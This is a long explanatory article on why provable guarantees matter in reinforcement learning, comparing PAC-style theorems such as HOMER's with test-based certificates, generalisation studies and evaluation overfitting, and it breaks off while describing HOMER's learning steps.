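# Why provable guarantees help in reinforcement learning: new environments and the diagnosis of failures

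## The argument and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in a system, the system returns a numerical reward, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024), in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, list applications including steering stratospheric balloons, managing power grids and aligning large language models with human preferences.

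Most researchers judge a new method by letting it learn in each of a standard set of simulated environments, often games, and comparing scores. A smaller group proves that if the environment meets certain conditions, the method will find a nearly optimal way of acting within a stated number of attempts.

The difference matters to a developer who has a method that worked in a dozen environments and must now use it in a new one. Suppose the dozen were games and simulated robots, and the new task is to adjust doses of a blood thinner or to sell a large block of shares over one trading day. Nobody has tried the method on that task. The developer can trust the twelve successes or run more tests, though those tests will also take place in other environments unless they involve real patients or real money. The developer can also look for a method that comes with a proof, but it may have scored worse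 in the games, and somebody will have to check that the proof's conditions hold for the new task.

### A lock with ten buttons

A toy problem is enough to define the terms. It is a shortened version of a combination lock that Dipendra Misra (2020) used in the blog post *HOMER* as a hard case for learning.

The agent faces a keypad with ten buttons and presses three of them in turn. Before each press, the lock is either jammed or in one of two good positions. Each good position has exactly one right button, which is different for the two positions. Pressing it moves the lock to one of the two good positions of the next stage, with equal chance. Any other button jams the lock permanently. The agent sees only a noisy photograph, from which a good enough observer could work out the position. If all three presses are right, the lock opens and the agent receives a reward of 1. Jamming the lock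 immediately gives the agent a reward of 0.1.

The lock is the *environment*, the system that responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. An *episode* is one attempt of three presses, after which the lock resets. The *horizon*, H, is the number of actions in an episode, so here H = 3. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from what the agent observes, for example "when the photograph looks like this, press 7". The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it earns per episode. A policy that always finds the right button has value 1, and one that jams the lock at once has value 0.1. Pressing at random opens the lock one time in a thousand, for a value of about 0.101, so an agent that goes by average reward can hardly tell random pressing from deliberate jamming. The lock is equally likely to be in either good position at each stage, so even the best memorised string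 of three buttons opens it only one time in eight.

A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that produces a policy from experience. A crude one would press buttons at random, record every episode in which the lock opened, and copy those presses when it saw a similar photograph. On a three-press lock, it needs about a thousand episodes per opening, which is tolerable. Somebody who tried it on twelve different three-press locks would record twelve successes. If a thirteenth lock needed fifteen presses, the first opening would take about thirty thousand years at a thousand attempts a second. Misra's original lock has a horizon of 100, so random pressing succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

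### Two claims and an earlier remark

Misra published the post on hunch.net, a machine learning blog, the week after ICML 2020 (the International Conference on Machine Learning). At the conference, Misra, Mikael Henaff, Akshay Krishnamurthy and John Langford had presented HOMER, an algorithm that provably learns in environments like the long lock. Most of the post explains HOMER, but in one short passage Misra gives two reasons to care whether an algorithm is provable.

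Researchers can test an algorithm in only finitely many environments, "in practice somewhere between 1 and 20". Misra argues that without a guarantee, they do not know how it will behave in a new one, and that this matters most where failure has serious consequences, as in health or finance. The range of 1 to 20 is a working researcher's impression rather than a count, but the argument would still hold for a much larger number, since any number of tests is finite.

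The claim about diagnosis is that if a provable algorithm "fails to consistently give the desired result", at least one of its assumptions must be false. The developer can look for the violated assumption and either repair it or conclude that the algorithm does not suit the problem. An algorithm supported only by test scores has no such list of assumptions to check. The word "consistently" is needed because a guarantee allows for an occasional bad run, as the definition below shows.

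Langford had made the argument about new environments on the same blog two years before, in *A Real World Reinforcement Learning Research Program* (2018). Langford criticized the research style that DeepMind and OpenAI had made popular, in which researchers modify algorithms and try them out in simulated environments. Success in a simulated world, Langford wrote, shows that an algorithm works in that world, but the algorithm can succeed in 30 such worlds and still easily fail in the 31st. The post dates from the middle of 2018, since Langford invites job applicants in it to get in touch at ICML, which met that July.

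Langford also considered the reply that some underlying process may generate the problems people bring to reinforcement learning. If the 30 worlds are a sample from that process, ordinary statistics would allow some inference to the 31st. Langford called this shaky in practice, because the problems that actually turn up come from an unknown future that keeps changing. Thirty successes are respectable evidence if the next environment comes from the same source as the tested ones, but they may be worth very little if it doesn't. A developer who relies on tests alone usually can't tell from the scores which is the case.

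The 31st world could be an ordinary one. Elsewhere in the post, Langford describes two kinds of problem on which the popular algorithm families commonly need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of states. In "antishaped" problems, short-term rewards lead away from long-term ones, as the 0.1 for jamming does in the toy lock. In "keylock" problems, only one long sequence of correct choices leads to reward, which is also true of the toy lock.

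Langford still saw a place for experiments. The post proposed building theories of which sub-problems of reinforcement learning are tractable while also working on real applications, with "some emphasis on empirics". Misra's post also includes an experiment, in which HOMER solves the lock and PPO, a widely used algorithm, fails even with an added bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The dispute is over what conclusions experiments alone can support.

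### What a guarantee is

Misra calls an algorithm provable if, for any two numbers ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) between 0 and 1, it finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, in a number of episodes that is polynomial in the relevant quantities. To put this in symbols, write V(π) for the value of a policy π, π* for the best policy, and π̂ for the policy that the algorithm returns after N episodes. Then, provided the assumptions hold,

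P[ V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

ε is the largest shortfall in average reward that the developer will accept. With ε = 0.05, the policy for the toy lock must have a value of at least 0.95, so it must open the lock at least 94% of the time, with the rewards for jamming making up the difference. Because the shortfall is averaged over episodes, a dosing policy could be within ε of the best and still treat a few patients badly.

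The number δ is the chance that the learning run as a whole goes wrong, because the episodes were unrepresentative or the algorithm's random choices were unlucky. It is easy to misread as the failure rate of the finished policy. If a hundred developers each run the algorithm independently with δ = 0.01, on average at most one of them will get a policy that misses the ε target.

N is the amount of experience the algorithm needs, and it depends on ε, δ and the size of the problem. N must be polynomial, which rules out the crude algorithm. For environments small enough to treat every state separately, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the sharp rate as S·A·H³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Doubling the horizon H, other things equal, multiplies that number by eight. By comparison, doubling the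 lock's horizon from 50 to 100 increases the attempts needed by random pressing from 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

"Best" here also means best within a class of policies that the developer supplies, such as all the policies that a neural network of a certain design can express. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the post, defines π* this way. If every policy in the class is poor, a policy within ε of the best one is poor too.

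The guarantee depends on its *assumptions*, which are the conditions on the environment, the data or the class of models that the theorem needs. HOMER's, in brief, are that a small number of hidden states generate the observations, that each observation can come from only one of those states, that the agent can reach every state with reasonable probability, and that the model classes are rich enough. The theorem covers every environment that meets its assumptions, including ones that nobody has built yet, which no list of test scores can do. It guarantees nothing about other environments. So the developer with the thirteenth environment has to check whether the assumptions hold there, which helps only if that is easier than finding out whether the algorithm will work. Steier tells practitioners to verify the assumptions before they apply any guarantee, and warns that applying a bound for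 linear models to arbitrary neural-network features can produce "misleading confidence".

Leslie Valiant introduced this form of statement in the 1980s for classification, where a program learns to sort examples into categories. It became known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, with "probably" referring to δ and "approximately" to ε. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved polynomial bounds for general Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They published a first version in 1998, and Langford's reading list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* includes a precursor by Claude-Nicolas Fiechter from 1994. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, then brought the scattered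 results into one framework, which they called PAC-MDP. They covered Kearns and Singh's algorithm E3, its successor R-MAX, and Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm they had developed with Langford and Eric Wiewiora. Their theorems bound the number of steps on which the agent acts noticeably worse than the best policy, whereas Misra's definition counts the episodes until the algorithm returns a good policy.

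### Learning afresh and carrying over

Suppose a locksmith changes which buttons on a lock are correct. A policy trained on the old buttons will now jam the lock on nearly every attempt, but the algorithm that produced the policy can be run again from scratch and will learn the new buttons about as fast as it learned the old ones. Whether a method "works in a new environment" therefore depends on whether we mean the policy or the algorithm, and much of the confusion about guarantees comes from not specifying which.

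*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a training algorithm as something that "takes an MDP as input and outputs a policy", where an MDP is a Markov decision process. A guarantee for a learning algorithm covers this whole process. In any environment that meets the assumptions, the algorithm will produce a policy that is good in that environment after gathering its N episodes there. A guarantee for a trained policy covers only the output, which must do well in a new environment without further learning.

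Misra's claim about new environments is about the learning algorithm. This is clear from the definition of "provable", which refers to the number of episodes the algorithm needs to learn. Ordinary benchmark results and Langford's thirty worlds are also evidence about learning algorithms. Soemers and colleagues describe how researchers show that an algorithm is general by showing that it can learn effectively in many environments of a suite, such as the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment.

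Research on "generalisation" mostly tests trained policies rather than an algorithm's ability to learn in a new environment. Most standard formulations, according to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), concern new environments whose observations, dynamics or rewards differ from those seen in training. In a typical test, researchers train an agent on some levels of a game such as CoinRun and then run it on levels it has not seen. A high score is evidence that the trained policy generalises, and some evidence that the algorithm tends to produce policies that carry over to similar levels. It is no evidence that the algorithm would learn anything if it were trained from scratch in a hospital.

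*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) cites many studies in which slight changes to the environment, as small as those a simulator error could cause, led to catastrophic drops in an agent's performance. These results are a concern for anyone who plans to train a policy in simulation and deploy it unchanged. But they don't count against Misra's claim, because a trained agent's failure doesn't show how its algorithm would perform if it were trained from scratch in the changed environment.

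Some agents fall in between. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes policies that are robust to variations in the environment from policies that adapt to them. In meta reinforcement learning, an agent first trains on a range of environments, then adjusts to a new one after a little experience there. A proof for such an agent has to assume that the old and new environments have similar structures. HOMER's theorem doesn't need that assumption because HOMER starts from scratch in each environment.

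An algorithm that starts from nothing must collect its N episodes in the new environment, and by the definition above it may act badly in every one of them. This is awkward for Misra's own examples, health and finance, where unexpected failures are most serious and thousands of episodes of trial and error are therefore hardest to justify. As Steier notes, a clinical trial cannot go on assigning a harmful treatment while the algorithm converges. The developer could gather the episodes in a simulator instead, but then the theorem covers only the simulator. Whether the resulting policy also works on patients is again a question about a trained policy, which HOMER's guarantee does not cover. To answer it, the developer needs a *certificate*: a bound, computed from data and valid with a stated confidence, on how well that one policy performs.

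## What tests in a limited number of environments can show

The simplest certificate needs only a count of successes. It is valid in the favourable case where the developer draws the test environments independently and at random from the *task distribution*, the probability distribution that future environments will also come from. For example, a factory might make locks by a fixed random recipe. The developer takes n locks off the line for testing, and customers get later locks from the same line.

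The developer first fixes a standard of success, such as opening the lock in at least 90% of attempts. Let p be the unknown probability that the method misses this standard in a randomly drawn environment. It meets the standard in all n test environments with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, an unbroken run of successes is unlikely, so a developer who has seen one can rule out every p that would have given the run a probability below 5%. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. With 95% confidence, then,

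p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Test environments | Upper bound on failure rate after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 33.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A method that succeeds in all 20 environments, the top of Misra's range, could still fail in nearly one new environment in seven. After success in all 30 of Langford's worlds, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. When a method succeeds in all n environments and n is large, the upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n, so lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many environments.

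The 95% describes how the test procedure performs over repeated use. If the true failure rate were above 13.9%, fewer than 5% of developers who each drew twenty environments would see successes in all twenty.

The second column of bounds uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to certify policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. The paper avoids the usual textbook interval, which relies on a bell-curve approximation and becomes unreliable when the failure rate is close to 0 or 1. After twenty successes and no failures, the textbook interval would contain only zero.

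The formula applies to both learning algorithms and trained policies, though most published certificates are for policies. The developer has to test whichever one the claim is about. Testing an algorithm requires a full training run in every sampled environment, and 299 training runs usually take far more compute than running a finished policy in 299 environments.

### When success itself has to be estimated

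So far we have assumed that the developer knows for certain whether the method meets the standard in each environment. In practice, an environment may be random, and the developer sees only a finite number of runs. A policy that opens a lock in 92 of 100 attempts may have a true success rate of 88%, which is below a standard of 90%.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., ICML 2026) presents a certificate that accounts for both sources of uncertainty. Its inputs are a finished policy, trained by any method, and n environments drawn independently from the task distribution.

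The developer first runs the policy m times in each environment and computes a lower bound on its value there. Each bound may be wrong with probability at most β. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality and subtract √(ln(1/β)/(2m)) from the observed average. At β = 0.0001, the amount subtracted is 0.215 for 100 runs and 0.068 for 1,000.

The developer then chooses a required value B and counts as failures the k environments whose lower bound falls below B, even though the policy may be good enough in some of them. The remaining n − k environments look like successes, but a few of their bounds may be wrong. With 250 environments and β = 0.0001, the chance of at least one wrong bound is about 2.5%, which is too high for a certificate that should hold with 99% confidence.

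The theorem therefore requires only some number K of the remaining bounds to be right. If δ is the permitted probability that the whole certificate is wrong, the certified failure rate ε solves

δ/(n + 1) − P[fewer than K of the n − k bounds are right] = P[at most n − K failures in n draws, if the failure rate is ε].

The left side is the allowed probability of error, minus the part already set aside for wrong bounds, divided by n + 1. The division accounts for trying every K and keeping the one with the best result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy then has a value of at least B in a fraction 1 − ε of the environments in the distribution.

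If the developer knew every value exactly and saw no failures, the equation would reduce to (1 − ε)ⁿ = δ/(n + 1), which is the zero-failure bound with a smaller allowed probability of error. Having to estimate the values makes the bound noticeably looser. For 250 environments, all with lower bounds above B, the zero-failure formula gives a maximum failure rate of 1.8% at 99% confidence, whereas the theorem with β = 0.0001 gives about 5.9%.

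Schnitzer and colleagues first show the method in a small grid world where they can compute the right answer. An agent has to take five steps to the right. At each step it slips with probability p, which ends the episode, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵. Environments differ only in p, which is drawn from a known distribution. If the required success rate is 50%, the policy is good enough wherever p is at most 12.9%. They sampled 250 values of p, ran the policy 1,000 times for each, and computed certificates at 99% confidence for every possible threshold on the success rate. The certified share of good environments stayed below the true share but close to it.

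The next tests used four harder settings. In BridgeWorld, an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges. Cheetah and Walker are simulated robots whose mass and size vary, and in Zones an agent follows formal instructions about which areas to visit and avoid. For comparison, the true shares were estimated from ten million runs per setting. The certificates were below these estimates in every case and were tightest where the policy was most reliable. In BridgeWorld, they correctly ranked the longer but less slippery route as safer.

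The number of environments needed does not grow with the complexity of each environment, because the method uses only the scores. An earlier method, published in 2025 by three of the four researchers, estimated transition probabilities within each environment, and its bounds became much looser on a larger grid.

The certificate concerns a policy's average performance within a new environment. This suits a robot that will work in one warehouse for years and may occasionally drop a box. Schnitzer and colleagues note that medical decisions may instead require a bound on the outcome of the next episode. Standard statistical methods can provide this bound, but the developer can use only one run from each sampled environment, because runs that share an environment are not independent samples.

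### Using the same environments for training and certification

The theorem above assumes the policy is fixed before testing, so the test environments cannot be used to train it. This is wasteful when environments are scarce. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistical learning theory, lets a developer train and certify a policy on the same environments, but the guarantee weakens the further training moves the policy from a starting guess.

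Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied this to robots. Their robot draws its policy at random from a distribution P, which training adjusts. The developer must choose a starting distribution P₀ before seeing any of the environments. Let C(P) be the average cost in new environments, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ĉ(P) the average cost in the n training environments. With probability at least 1 − δ,

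C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ].

KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from P₀. If P₀ spreads its weight evenly over 50 candidate policies and training puts all the weight on one, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. At 99% confidence, the square root then adds 0.24 to the cost for 100 environments and 0.026 for 10,000. The penalty grows with the number of candidates because a larger set is more likely to include one that did well by luck.

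In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders. The researchers optimised over a set of 50 steering rules, used a sharper form of the bound, and estimated the true success rate from 100,000 further environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Estimated true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

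Training in more environments barely improved the vehicle's driving, but it brought the guaranteed success rate closer to the actual rate. The gap was wider when training adjusted ten continuous steering parameters. With 100 environments, the guaranteed rate was 77.6%, while the actual rate was estimated at 92.5%. A neural network for grasping objects, trained on 2,000 of them, had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%.

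Majumdar and colleagues also trained a policy for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. In a real netted area, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result agrees with the guarantee but does little to confirm it, since two failures in 20 trials rule out only failure rates above 28.3%. The guarantee also covers only simulated environments, not the netted area.

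Steier points out that the basic PAC-Bayes bound assumes bounded losses and independent data, and that typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions. Successive observations in an episode, for example, depend on each other. Majumdar and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each whole environment as one data point, with a cost between 0 and 1. They still need the environments to be independent draws. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that PAC-Bayes bounds have since become more common in robot learning, and stresses that a meaningful guarantee depends on how the data were generated.

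Some certificates don't cover new environments. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of evaluation runs to obtain tight bounds on how well a trained policy for a simulated walking robot will do in further runs of the same task. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the developer sampled environments or only episodes.

### Environments chosen by hand

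People choose the environments in a benchmark suite rather than sampling them at random, and *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) observes that they usually design tests of generalisation by intuition. Without random sampling, the 13.9% figure doesn't apply to any wider population of environments. Suppose half of the locks that customers own need fifteen presses, but all twenty in the test suite need three because longer ones take too long to simulate. The crude algorithm from the first section would pass all twenty tests and fail for half of the customers.

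A large test suite does not solve this. If 2,995 test locks all need three presses, the developer learns a lot about three-press locks but nothing about other locks.

### Methods tuned on the test

The bound also fails if the developer has used the test environments to choose the method. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues raised this problem in a 2009 workshop paper, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that many results rested on very few environments and often showed the best settings found after ad hoc tuning.

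*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011), a later paper by the same researchers, defines evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation without doing well in the conditions it was supposed to represent. The paper is mainly about learning algorithms. In Mountain Car, a standard problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Researchers know the best policy for this problem, so a designer could write an "algorithm" that follows it from the start. It would beat every program that actually learns, but it would be useless elsewhere. Honest researchers can unintentionally do a milder version of this, because a simulator lets them try as many settings as they like.

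Whiteson and colleagues tried 3,024 configurations for each of three families of algorithms. If somebody tests that many configurations on twenty random environments, and each configuration fails in 30% of environments, a given one passes all twenty tests with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. On average, two or three of the 3,024 will have perfect scores. A developer who reports one of these and applies the zero-failure formula will get an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 30%. A valid correction for choosing among 3,024 candidates would raise the bound to about 42%. It is usually better to test the chosen configuration on a fresh set of environments.

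Whiteson and colleagues tested algorithms in new environments, which they made by randomly varying the noise, starting conditions and observation scale of Mountain Car and two other standard problems. For each problem, they tuned the algorithms on 25 environments and then had the selected algorithm learn in 100 new ones. An algorithm that worked out the range of its observations itself did significantly better than one with a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and roughly matched a third that was given the correct range in advance. In a single environment the experiment would have shown no benefit, since a designer could have found the right range by trial and error.

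Testing on environments drawn from a distribution protects only against overfitting to particular environments. If the designer knows the distribution, the algorithm may suit it but still do badly on the distribution it meets in practice. Whiteson and colleagues therefore also proposed a secret version, in which a trusted third party keeps the distribution hidden. They thought this was feasible for competitions but probably not for comparing algorithms over many years.

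### A future unlike the past

Even if the developer samples test environments at random and keeps them fresh, the certificate covers only the distribution they came from, which was Langford's worry about the 31st world. *CORE-RL* includes an example with a fixed policy. GS and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, using TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that limits safety costs. They counted an episode as a failure if the robot missed its goal or exceeded its safety budget, so that a policy could not look safe by stopping early. In 10,000 episodes without added noise, the policy failed 2.9% of the time. The upper bound on its failure rate was 3.3%, below the required limit of 5%.

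Random disturbances to the robot's actions alone made almost no difference. But when GS and colleagues disturbed both actions and observations, the same policy failed in 68% of episodes at the highest level of Gaussian noise they tried. The certificate for the noiseless environment was correct, and 10,000 episodes were plenty to support it, but running more episodes without noise would not have revealed the problem. GS and colleagues respond by testing the policy at a grid of noise levels and certifying it only for those where it passes. The buyer then knows which of the tested levels the policy can tolerate, though somebody still has to decide which disturbances to include.

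Majumdar and colleagues give a bound that still holds if the distribution of environments changes by a limited amount. They trained the vehicle among smaller obstacles and certified it for fields in which larger ones were more common. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, compared with an estimated rate of 91.8%. The guarantee for the training distribution alone was 93.0%. The 80.3% guarantee holds for every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0819 from the original. They could calculate this limit because they had designed both distributions. A hospital or a trading firm would have to assume a limit on how much future conditions will differ from past ones.

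Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Consider any learning algorithm that has succeeded in a finite set of environments and now has a million episodes to open a lock with ten buttons. Opening it takes twelve presses, and only one of the 10¹² possible sequences works. The screen stays blank and the reward is zero until the lock opens, so before its first success the algorithm's behaviour cannot depend on which sequence is right. In a million episodes it tries at most a million sequences, so at least one of the 10¹² has a chance of no more than one in a million of being tried. If that sequence is the right one, the algorithm will almost certainly fail, however well it did in the earlier environments.

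For a fixed policy, an even simpler construction is to copy an environment in which the policy succeeded and change the final step so that the policy's usual action there earns no reward.

HOMER would also fail on the blank lock. Its theorem excludes that lock because HOMER assumes that each observation can come from only one hidden state, and the same blank screen appears whether or not the lock is jammed. Tests and proofs both lead to statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the method works with high probability", so the difference Misra draws between them is one of degree.

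The conditions of HOMER's guarantee concern the new environment itself, so a developer can at least try to examine it for hidden states and ambiguous observations. A statistical test instead requires that the new environment come from the same source as the tested ones, and examining that environment closely may not reveal whether it does. However, the test works for methods like PPO that have no useful theorem for the problem at hand.

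### Measured drops in unseen environments

The results in this part all concern fixed policies, so they are not evidence about retrained algorithms.

Much of the early evidence comes from games with randomly generated levels, such as CoinRun, from 2018, and the later Procgen suite. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents that had all achieved optimal rewards in training could perform very differently in new environments. Adding randomness during training, a common precaution, did not reliably prevent or detect overfitting.

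Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, trained PPO on 50 levels of Procgen's Maze game. As training went on, the agent's average reward on new mazes fell below that of the random policy the agent had started with.

A more recent study, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), shows how much such results can depend on the test procedure. Researchers usually report the difference between scores on training levels and on new ones, but this does not show whether the agent learned anything that carries over. The study therefore compares PPO with an agent that presses buttons at random. PPO's trained policy gives each action a probability, and the tester can either draw actions from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In a game called Miner, drawing actions gave 5.1 times the random agent's score on new levels, while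 always taking the most likely action scored below the random agent in every run. Across eight games, five of the policies were clearly better than random on new levels when the tester drew actions, and the one for Heist was indistinguishable from random. The study also examined twelve published codebases and found that the test code in nine of them did not explicitly choose between the two procedures.

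Other studies have changed the physics. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO to control simulated bodies and tested it on versions with different mass, friction or gravity. PPO's rewards on those versions stayed low throughout training, although it performed steadily in the original environment. The paper's method, which adjusts the training reward according to results in separate validation environments, did better.

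An agent may score low in such a test because it overfitted or because the designer withheld information it needed. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality* points out that many simulated robots observe only their current positions and velocities, from which they cannot work out the strength of gravity. If low and high gravity call for different actions, no policy that reacts only to the current observation can be best in both. A developer would supply the missing information by letting the policy use past observations, and more training environments would not help.

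Performance can also drop after a change that isn't physical. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), agents learned to attack a simulated computer network under five different assignments of internet addresses. They used DQN, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action. On an unseen assignment, their win rates averaged 28.03% lower than when agents were trained and tested on the same configuration. The drop occurred even though the researchers had removed the addresses from the agents' description of the network's state.

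Results for language models are more mixed. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models in one text-based environment and tested them in others. Training in an online shop, a simulated household or a question-answering task improved average scores elsewhere, though by less than in the training environment. Training in BabyAI, where the agent follows instructions in a grid world, instead lowered the average score of seven-billion-parameter models in the other environments by 3.23 points. Their score in the online shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25, and they had trouble using the actions that were valid there. An average over several new environments can therefore hide a large drop in one of them.

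*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared language models trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions with models trained directly on its test questions. The two did almost equally well, whereas models trained to imitate example answers showed a large gap in the same comparison. This could mean that reinforcement learning generalises better, but the paper suggests that the training and test questions may be too similar for the comparison to reveal much. If so, a good score on the test questions is weak evidence of how well a model would do on a different kind of problem.

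The researchers chose which changes to test, often because they expected trouble, so these numbers show that large drops happen but not how often a developer should expect them.

### Why the best training policy can do badly elsewhere

Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent that plays perfectly in its training environments can do poorly in new ones from the same source, even when another agent could do better.

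In one thought experiment, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so the map is the better strategy there and ordinary reinforcement learning will select it. But the robot has seen only a few maps. If it reads new ones correctly 80% of the time, it will do worse in new zoos than a robot that looks through the windows, even though looking through the windows was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

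The new zoos come from the same distribution as the old ones, but the robot knows less about them. The map contains the answer, but it is partly hidden from the robot because many ways of reading maps fit the training examples and give different results for the new map. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a partially observed problem. In each episode, the agent faces one of the environments consistent with its training data, without knowing which. If the agent's beliefs about the possible environments are well founded, its expected test performance is its average performance over them. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for any one of these environments can do arbitrarily badly on average.

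For example, an agent might play a game in which it sees a picture of a piece of clothing and keeps guessing what it is until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. In training, the best policy guesses the correct label at once. If a new picture leaves the agent 80% sure of a shirt and 20% sure of a coat, the policy learned in training guesses "shirt" every time, because it reacts only to the picture, which does not change. If the game stops after twenty guesses, this policy loses 20 points one time in five, for an average loss of 4. An agent that switches to "coat" after a wrong guess loses 0.2 points on average.

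Even an agent without memory can do better by guessing at random. It does best if it guesses each answer in proportion to the square root of that answer's probability, so it should guess "shirt" two thirds of the time, which gives an average loss of about 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues ran a version of this game with real clothing images. Agents that changed their guesses did better than the standard agent on new images, although all of them did equally well in training.

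*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a shorter account of the same research, describes the corresponding failure in mazes. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest may walk into a wall, see the same view, and repeat the move until time runs out. This may also be why the Miner policy scored below random when it always took its most likely action, though that study's results do not establish the cause.

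The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is about a particular situation, so randomness alone is not a complete solution. Ghosh and colleagues proposed LEEP, a method that approximates this uncertainty. It trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which can still choose any action that at least one of the four is likely to choose. With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels of three Procgen games and about equally well on a fourth. In the 50-level Maze experiment, it avoided PPO's decline. Ghosh and colleagues call their approximation crude, and four games are a small sample, but the experiments support their explanation of why training scores are misleading.

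The problem arises because the agent has to act in the new zoo without further training. An algorithm that could learn there from scratch would find out which map readings were wrong, but only after many failed visits. A developer who must deploy a fixed policy can detect the problem beforehand by testing the policy in zoos it has never seen, drawn from the same source as those it will work in.

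## Reading a guarantee: what it covers and what it costs

A developer who cannot sample from the environments a method will face may still be able to use a theorem about every environment of a certain type. HOMER's theorem is a good one to learn from because its conditions are explicit and its proof includes the constants that most summaries leave out. Misra and colleagues also ran the algorithm, so a reader can compare what the proof requires with what worked.

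### Block MDPs and the full-size lock

The theorem is about *Block MDPs*, which have a finite number of *latent states* that the agent never sees directly. At each step, the current latent state produces a random observation and the agent chooses an action. The next latent state depends only on the current one and the action. There may be infinitely many possible observations, as with camera images, but each can come from only one latent state, so every state has its own block of observations. A function called the *decoder* maps each observation to its state, and the agent has to learn this function from experience. Episodes have a fixed length and a total reward between 0 and 1.

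A single camera image often breaks the rule about observations, since two corridors can look identical. In a Minecraft example, Misra and colleagues therefore treat the whole history of images as the observation.

Their experiment uses the ten-button lock from the first section, but with 100 presses instead of three. The lock cannot start jammed, so it has 299 latent states. Jamming it gives a reward of 0.1 only half of the time. But random pressing almost never opens the lock, so an agent learns from its rewards only that jamming is rewarded. The two good positions need different buttons at about 90 of the 100 steps, so a memorised string of buttons opens the lock with probability at most about 2⁻⁹⁰.

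The agent receives 128 numbers instead of a photograph. They encode the position and the step, plus some random noise, and a fixed rotation mixes them so that no single number reveals the position.

### How HOMER learns the lock

HOMER works through the lock one step at a time. Suppose it already has a few policies that between them reach every latent state at step 40, a set that Misra and colleagues call a *policy cover*. It can then explore step 41 by following one of these policies and pressing a random button, which is right one time in ten. This replaces a single search that has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success with about a hundred searches that each have a 1 in 10 chance.

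To extend the cover by one step, HOMER does the following:

1. It follows a randomly chosen policy from the cover, records the observation x, presses a random button a, and records the next observation x′. It then collects a second transition in the same way.
2. It flips a coin. On heads, it stores the first transition as it happened and labels it real. On tails, it replaces x′ with the next observation from the second transition and labels the result an impostor.
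3. After many repetitions, it trains a classifier to tell real transitions from impostors. The classifier doesn't use x and x′ directly. It first reduces each of them to one of N codes.
4. For each code of x′, it learns a policy that reaches observations with that code as often as possible. These N policies are the cover for the next step.

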